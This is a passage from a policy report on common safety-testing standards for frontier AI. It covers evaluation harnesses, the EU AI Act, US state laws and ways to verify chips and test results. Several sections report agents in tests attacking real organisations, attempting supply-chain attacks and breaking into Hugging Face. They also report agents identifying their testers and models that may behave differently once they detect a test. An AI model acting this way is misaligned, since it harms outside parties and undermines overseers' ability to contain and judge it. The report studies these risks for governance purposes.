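| Scoring | Say in advance how to count cheating, refusals and technical failures | Whose laws and values define harm |
| Reporting | Give the model version, settings, safeguards and uncertainty, and keep full records | Which results are too dangerous to publish |

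Publishing two scores for each model, one from a common harness and one from the strongest harness, would settle much of the argument about harnesses. The first lets governments compare models, and the second gives a better idea of what a determined user could do. The ARC Prize Foundation has in effect already done this for Astra. For safety decisions, a regulator should give more weight to the higher score, unless the model got it by cheating.

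A fixed budget could quickly become outdated. In the July 2025 exercise, models gained almost nothing from budgets above one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Since then, UK AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power changes an agent's measured ability and how fast AI seems to be improving. A limit chosen in 2025 might have made later models look safer than they were.

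The rule for handling uncertain test results may matter most. If a company must add safeguards unless testers show that its model is below the threshold, it will want to pay for more test runs. If it must add them only once testers show that the model is above the threshold, it benefits from a small sample. A standards body could write either rule, but a government should decide which one to use.

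### Tests that wear out

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest hacking test. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company with valuable research to protect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that the models solved it the first time the institute used it. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in just over five hours without human help.

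The simulated company had no security staff, and the institute had removed the models' usual safeguards, so the result does not prove that the models could break into a well-defended company. But the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models carried out original security research that it had not seen before and may be able to do more than the test required.

Zero Energy can still show whether other companies' models have caught up, but it cannot measure how much better the next OpenAI model is. An international committee would probably take longer than five months to agree on a replacement. Standardising how testers build, run and retire tests would be wiser than writing particular tests into a standard.

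Long simulations are also difficult to repeat. If each takes five hours, 100 runs would take about three weeks one after another, or a great deal of computing power to run at the same time.

Some tests also become less useful over time because developers train models on the questions or similar ones. The American institute has tried to avoid this by working with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that model developers have not seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Keeping the questions secret keeps the test useful for longer, but it makes international testing harder. Ten governments are more likely to leak the questions than one, and a country that cannot see them has to trust the government that wrote them.

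### When a test escapes

In the summer of 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation at the UK institute, agents took what UK AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute paused testing and tightened its security. In October it said some of the security work was still unfinished. It also investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install).

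The institute had published a toolkit for isolating AI agents a year before and had more experience than almost any other public body. Governments just starting to test agents should not assume they would do better. The risk may also grow with newer models. According to The Next Web, the institute reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attacks took place inside a simulation.

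Adan and colleagues want every participating institute to have direct access to models and lead part of the work. That would help Kenya form its own judgement, but each new site that runs hacking agents would need costly isolation and monitoring staff, which makes it harder to spread testing more fairly among countries. Governments could start by letting more institutes run tests that do not involve hacking, and share a few secure sites for tests that do.

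### Models that know they are being tested

The safest test environments are artificial, but models sometimes detect this. In the July 2025 exercise, the agents' tools only simulated actions such as sending money or looking up records, to prevent real harm. When asked to produce a fake identity and an application for a US Social Security number, one agent complied but remarked that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which agents seemed to detect that the situation was not real.

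Agents can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This threatens the validity of a test, because testing is meant to predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so the test would understate the danger. It might also do something harmful on the assumption that nobody can get hurt, as the agent with the fake identity may have done, and the test could then overstate the danger. Testers cannot simply adjust the score, because the error can go either way.

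If a model recognises the test every time, 100 runs will give a precise estimate of how it behaves in tests but still will not show how it behaves outside them. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, and the Network advises them to report any they find. But a model may notice without writing it down, and the Network says measuring this kind of awareness is still an open research problem.

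More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise as tests, but also more dangerous if the isolation failed. Testers could partly avoid this trade-off by watching how models behave in ordinary use after release, but any harm the models caused then would be real.

### What the institutes can and cannot do

The UK institute has tested many of the leading models before release, but no law gives it a right to do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement is. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

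The gap was short, but a company might release a model in that time. The gap also showed that a company's willingness to cooperate is not enough, because its own government can ask it to stop. A British law might not help much, since it could not easily force a California company to hand over a model it had not yet offered in Britain.

The institute has more influence over how others test, because several national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. Shared software can make testing methods more alike without a treaty, since testers who use the same program are less likely to repeat the mismatch in the 2024 maths scores.

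On 12 October 2026 the institute also set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need, and how it will develop them with industry and others. It aims to produce best practice that could later inform formal standards. This is slower than writing rules immediately, but without this work a standards body would have little tested material to use.

The American institute was renamed again to match the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, it issued ten practices for dealing with incidents during training and testing. They cover agents that act without instructions and get around the controls on them.

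According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notify the government. These steps would have addressed failures such as OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face break-in. But the practices are voluntary, so any duty to test a model or report an incident has to come from a law.

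## Laws that already require risk assessment

Laws in the European Union, California, South Korea and China already require AI companies to assess the risks of some models, and more American states are following. Most of these laws let the company choose its own tests. China sets the number of test questions and the pass mark, but mainly to control the content of a chatbot's answers.

### What the EU asks of the largest models

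The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. A company can try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding this threshold.

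*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four duties. The company must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its infrastructure from attackers.

The evaluation has to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This requirement depends on such protocols existing. The Network's guidance of July 2026 comes closest, but it has gaps, so a company has to work out much of the method itself.

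The Act also has a gap in its coverage of unreleased models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before they reach the market. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it sells them. If such a prototype broke into someone's network, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks arising from a model's development. No court appears to have settled the point, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

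### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. The code's Safety and Security chapter comes closest to a legal manual for testing frontier models.

The company first identifies the risks, which must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then decides how much of each risk it will accept. For cyberattacks, it might decide not to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

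The company then tests the model. The Code generally requires independent outside evaluators, but a company does not need them if it has shown that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If the tests show that the risk is too high, the company must strengthen its safeguards and assess the risk again. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report on the model, including why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

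Companies set their own acceptance levels, as they did under the Seoul commitments. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must define measurable levels in advance, so they cannot relax them just before a release. This is an improvement because the AI Office can compare a company's release decision with the levels it set.

Signatories also recognise in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, so last year's method may no longer be enough as testers build better harnesses. This suits a field in which a new hacking test can be out of date the day it is released, but it gives companies less certainty than a fixed list of tests would.

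The Code is much more precise about incidents. A company must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to people's health, rights or property.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same legal duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code explains that companies that have not signed must demonstrate compliance by other means.

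### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The Commission can also require companies to give it access to their models, which governments elsewhere have to request. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, *Article 93* lets the Commission request better safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

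The AI Office has few staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could not run every important test 100 times on every frontier model, so the Office will have to choose which cases to pursue and rely on outside experts or on records the companies supply.

The Office began by sending formal questions later in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents model providers. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper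 summaries of their training data.

In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three campaign groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further. They want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about computing power and test results, and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where questions are not enough.

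Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months have passed, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules or ordered a model off the market. It at least asked the right questions in November, but the companies under investigation supply the answers.

### How a harmonised standard works

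The EU can give a technical standard something close to the force of law without writing the details into the statute. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers particular legal requirements. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it with experts from industry, universities and civil society. The Commission then checks the draft against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

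From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that authorities must assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then show that it meets the requirements. This is why most manufacturers follow harmonised standards, even though they are voluntary. Following the Code of Practice does not give a company this presumption.

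artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* shows that the presumption can extend to general-purpose models as well as to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But the current drafting covers only high-risk systems. No harmonised standard tells a company how to test a frontier model for hacking ability or loss of control.

Even the simpler standards are late. The first, EN 18286, covers how a company should organise its quality management and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 still in development, including the standard on risk management. A draft on logging, transparency and human oversight reached public comment in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* entry lists publication for May 2027.

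To speed up their work, the standards bodies had already announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well, and deal with leftover comments in the next edition. The compromise was reasonable but came too late to save the timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

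The duties for frontier models took effect without a standard in place, which in hindsight was wise. If these standards remain late, *Article 41*, also in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" under certain conditions, including for general-purpose models. This could be faster, but officials would be writing test methods that specialists have not yet agreed on.

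### The American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, these developers must publish a summary of their assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

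A company could meet these duties without hiring an outside evaluator, as long as it disclosed this. But California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Any voluntary promise the company writes into that framework therefore becomes enforceable, which may encourage companies to promise less.

The events of 2026 exposed a weakness in SB 53. As passed, the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has clearly grown. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not have qualified. That may help explain why California relied on more general laws when it sued OpenAI.

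New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The audits are the most important difference among the three laws, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework.

Two further California bills deal with the auditors. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court. That could attract companies to the scheme, but bodies competing for customers might be tempted to certify too easily. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, similar to the controls financial auditors have faced for decades.

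### South Korea, China and ISO/IEC 42001

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies whose systems exceed 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer could easily pay that amount, so the rules depend mostly on cooperation.

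China regulates AI services rather than models. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has needed a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it should decline, and no more than 5% of a third set, which it should answer.

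These are the clearest pass marks in any of the laws described here, and they show that a government can write a numerical standard for AI and make companies use it. But the questions mostly concern illegal content, discrimination and politics, so a model could pass them all and still be able to hack a bank. China's broader AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the best-known global standard for AI companies. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, audit itself and correct mistakes. An accredited firm can certify that the organisation does these things. The certifier does not run the model or measure its abilities, so one certified company could sell a harmless model and another a very dangerous one.

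The Commission found that, even as a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 has goals and definitions that do not match those of the AI Act, so it asked for EN 18286. A company with an ISO certificate can reuse much of its paperwork in Europe, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Required tests | Outside audit | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
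|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Evaluation and adversarial testing; four risks under the Code | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Risk assessment by the company's own method | No, but the company must disclose any outside role | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
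| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria | Risk assessment throughout the system's life | No | None fixed in the Act | 30 million won |
| China, generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Question banks with fixed pass marks | No, though officials run their own checks | 4 hours for major cyber incidents, under a general rule | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

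A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's extra duties but not those of California, New York or South Korea. None of the four laws uses a dangerous ability, such as hacking, as its main trigger. Computing power is easier to measure, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed computing threshold will gradually miss more of the dangerous models.

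### One model under three regimes

Suppose a company in Singapore with $20 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company wants to sell access to it in the EU and California, and to run a chatbot in China through a local subsidiary.

The company's lawyers can use one safety framework for both the EU and California. METR (2025) offers a free template based mainly on the EU's Code, and partly on companies' existing policies. The company sends the full version to the EU's AI Office and publishes a shorter one for California, which lets it remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. It can use the same hacking tests to support both its report to the AI Office and its published summary in California.

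Most of this is of little use in China. The subsidiary needs thousands of test questions in Chinese, and the model must refuse political questions that it could answer in Europe. If the company adds a filter on top of the model, its hacking test results still apply to the underlying model. If the company retrains the model to refuse, the Chinese version is in effect a different model, and the company should test it again.

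Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a shipping firm with offices in Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Shanghai. Nobody is hurt, and the AI company and the shipping firm both discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday. The firm's Shanghai office must report it by 1 p.m. that day if the authorities there would class it as a major cyber incident. Under the Code, the AI company must report it by Wednesday if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or by Saturday if it was only a serious breach. In California, the AI company may not have to report it.

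The company could meet the shortest deadline everywhere and fill in one form, since none of these laws forbids an early report. The harder problem is that an official in Beijing could learn of the escape days before anyone in the American government, because the United States has no general federal duty to report such an incident.

### Will the rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. This could well happen with AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company would rather do it once, and any safeguard added during training reaches users in every country. Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code, and METR's template helps others adopt the same structure.

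But similar documents do not prove that Europe is exporting its rules. The companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento both borrowed from them. The rules that have spread furthest are therefore those companies had already accepted. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a version of its Llama model in 2024, or add a safeguard only for European users.

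American opposition makes the EU's AI rules harder to export. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". A fine of 3% of OpenAI's turnover could well provoke a stronger reaction. The Commission might therefore hesitate to impose one, and other countries are less likely to copy a rule that it is afraid to enforce.

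The Trump administration also objects to state rules, and said in March 2026 that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had already created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the past year's main attempts to override state rules has been a statute. The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

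Proposals in Congress have moved closer to state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

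The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, still wants one standard for all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his own AI safety bill, objected at a debate on 1 December to freezing state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

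Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and they are well below the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A federal law therefore needs Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. For the next two years, California is more likely than Congress to shape American practice, because nearly all the leading developers have offices or customers there.

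The EU hopes the election will help it win support abroad for a global agreement. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU is renewing its push for one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen thinks that working with the new Congress offers a chance to discuss global rules, but that it will take time.

International standards bodies could establish common safety tests without a treaty. European bodies can adopt an ISO standard in full, and the Commission can then give it a presumption of conformity. California already requires large developers to explain how they take international standards into account. China and the United States both take part in ISO's work on AI, so a single ISO standard for running and reporting frontier model tests could enter several legal systems without any government copying another's law. The standard would have to be far more specific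 than ISO/IEC 42001, and the experts writing it would have to agree on choices that ten friendly governments have not yet settled.

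## What the cases share and what stands in the way of common standards

Anyone drafting a common testing standard would have to fit it around texts that differ in whom they bind and what they ask for.

| Text | Who is bound | Testing required | Evaluators' access | Common method | Incident reporting | Verification | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and companies, politically | Agreed in principle | Growing role for governments | Planned | No | No | None | None |
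| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, by their own promise | By each company's own method | As appropriate | No | No fixed duty | No | February 2025, for frameworks | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 endorsers, politically | No | No | Optional shared tools | No | No | None | None |
| The Call, 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, politically | Asked of companies | "Sufficient" | To be developed | Governments to share serious incidents | A future institution might enable it | None | None |
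| White House Accord, 2026 | Six American companies, voluntarily | Monitoring and an outside assessment | Left to company and auditor | To be discussed | To the board | The company's own auditor | None reported | None |
| US–China talks, 2026 | Two governments, without a joint text | No | No | Exchange of practices, on the American account | A channel, not yet defined | No | None for the channel | None |
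| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list, six and ten on the Canadian one; politically | Where national standards require it | "As appropriate" | Promised | Encouraged | No mechanism | None | None |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of the largest models sold in the EU | Yes | The Commission can demand it | Partly, in the Code | 2 to 15 days | The Commission can test models itself | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
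| California, SB 53 | Large developers | Risk assessment by own method | Company discloses any outside role | No | 15 days | No outside tests required | In force | $1 million per violation |
| China, generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Yes, mostly on content | Officials run their own checks | Yes, a national standard | 4 hours for major cyber incidents | Officials' checks | In force | Suspension of the service |

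Most of the signatories and lawmakers agree that a developer should check a frontier model for dangers before releasing it, and that someone outside the company should see at least some of the evidence. Since the break-ins of 2026, more of them also want governments to hear about serious incidents.

The declarations also all fail to specify how much access an evaluator needs, what score is too high, or who may stop a release. In the text published by Government.nl, the Paris signatories call rigorous evaluation standards an "absolute necessity", but as Stanciuc notes, they set no shared risk limits. Only laws impose penalties, and each law binds companies in one market. No text gives one government the means to check what another is doing.

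*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which governments endorse the same goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. It counts the Seoul ministers' statement as coordination and the joint tests by the British and American institutes as collaboration. By that distinction, nearly all the declarations so far are coordination.

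### The incentive to rush

A company that tests thoroughly may lose customers to one that does not, and countries worry about their rivals for a similar reason. A small game with invented numbers shows why promises alone may not help. Two sides each decide whether to test a new model properly or rush it out, and a higher number means a better result for that side.

| Own choice | Other side tests | Other side rushes |
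|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |

Each side does better by rushing, whatever the other side does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side rushes. Signing a declaration does not change these numbers, so both sides still rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both tested.

Suppose that a side caught rushing loses 2 points, and that the chance of catching it is *p*. Against a side that tests, rushing then scores 4 − 2*p* on average, while testing still scores 3. Rushing no longer has an advantage once *p* reaches one half. Above one half, testing is better even against a side that rushes, because rushing then averages 1 − 2*p*, which is less than the 0 from testing.

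The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be at least the 1 point gained by cheating. A 10% chance of detection is enough if the penalty is 10 points, but even certain detection is not enough if the penalty is half a point, which is probably closer to the embarrassment of breaking the Call or the Paris Declaration. Negotiators could also make cheating less rewarding. If proper testing took days instead of months, rushing alone might be worth only 3.2, and a 10% chance of losing 2 points would cancel the 0.2-point gain.

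Rushing alone could also endanger the side that rushes, because an escaped agent could attack its own country's networks. Suppose this risk reduces the value of rushing alone from 4 to 2. A side that expects the other to test now prefers to test too, even without a penalty for rushing, because 3 is more than 2. But a side that expects the other to rush will still rush, because 1 is more than 0.

Both outcomes are now stable, and which one the two sides reach depends on trust. If *q* is the chance that the other side will test, testing is worth 3*q* and rushing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so testing is better when *q* is above one half. In this version the two sides need assurance more than punishment. Published test records or visits to each other's test sites might provide that assurance.

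Which version fits better depends on the danger. If a model helps its owner's army or hackers, the side that rushes gains an advantage, so the first version fits. Loss of control fits the second better, since the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test attacked American companies. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September although no agreement required it to, which suggests that a company can see rushing as bad for itself. But the Trump administration mostly argues as if the first version were true, because it thinks a slowdown would help China catch up.

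The real race also has more than two competitors and starts again with every new model. Repetition can help if the competitors detect cheating, because they may then refuse to cooperate with the cheater in the next round.

### What an inspector would need to check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on computing figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

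*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into checking that a country's declarations are true and checking that it is not hiding anything else. To check declared work, an inspector has to confirm which model, data and code ran on the chips, and then confirm the test results. To check for hidden work, the inspector has to account for all the chips in known data centres and search for secret ones.

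How much of this is necessary depends on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale training. Inspectors would continuously check all chip use at declared sites, and operators would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

A testing standard needs less verification. If companies have to test a model before they sell it, the start of sales is public, and an inspector mainly has to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed. Hidden data centres matter more if the rule also covers models that companies use only internally, as it would have to if governments wanted to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

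### Chips, data centres and training runs

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of them, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends watching for large training runs because people do not yet understand dangerous AI well enough to ban it directly. Inspectors would ignore computers too weak for such a run, such as laptops.

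The size of a training run is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Ansari notes that a developer could stay below a computing threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers, adapting an existing model, or splitting the work among several sites.

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods for readiness. Five of them would help an inspector see how a country uses its chips.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
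|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Do not cover private data centres |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperative operators | 95% accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Power meters and infrared images | Usable now for finding large sites | Cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
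| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work among providers or countries |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

Chip meters would take up very little space. One design puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

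The bigger problem is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments can insist on them only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to last only about as long.

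The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari thinks they could help a regulator oversee cooperative companies in its own country. Inspectors would need better hardware to check a rival state, but it would not have to be unbreakable as long as they could reliably detect tampering.

External devices could monitor existing chips sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could trust the record, though the design is still schematic. Baker and colleagues also suggest using sensors such as power meters to check whether a cluster's declared work accounts for the electricity it used. If a country declared only half of its training, some of the electricity use would be unexplained.

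The methods that need the least new technology rely on people. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying, and consider the first ready to use. A secret training run on thousands of chips would involve many employees, any of whom might reveal it, though few might do so in a country that punishes leaks harshly.

The Paris signatories promised channels for whistleblowers, which is the closest they came to verification. They did not say whether foreign inspectors would see the whistleblowers' reports.

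### Test results

Test results are the most important thing to verify under a common testing standard. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its model could not complete the hacking tasks in a test, then sells a stronger version under the same name. To catch this, an evaluator needs proof that the test answers and the answers customers get came from the same model.

One way is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that produces a signed record of the program it ran. An outsider can check the signature without getting a copy of the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as near-term, estimating that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. Cloud providers already sell the underlying technology, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service for their models.

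*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes another way, which is cryptographic. The company first commits to its model's weights in a form that would expose any later change. When the model answers a question, the company also commits to a record of all the intermediate values in the calculation. The verifier then asks to see selected parts of the record and checks whether they are consistent with the weights. But the verifier has to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic does not show even to METR's embedded evaluators.

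*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that can check both a model's answers and its retraining. It divides the model's layers into blocks and stores fingerprints of the values that pass between them. If a customer doubts part of the work, secure hardware repeats only that part and compares the result. This takes much less computation than repeating a whole training run, but a single spot check can miss a fault elsewhere.

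All three methods can help show which model produced an answer, but none would reveal a weak test harness or a model that behaves better because it has recognised the test. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might establish that a model scored below a rule's limit even if nobody knew whether that limit improved safety.

They also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. A mechanism that can switch off another country's chips could itself be used as a weapon, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

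### What rivals can safely share

Governments that want to build such devices together must decide what they can safely tell each other. Bucknall and colleagues consider four technical areas and ask whether cooperation in each would make AI more dangerous overall, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

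Tests for chemical or biological weapons knowledge are much riskier to share. Some safety methods are also risky to share, because they improve the product too. Training a model on human feedback, for example, can make it more useful as well as safer.

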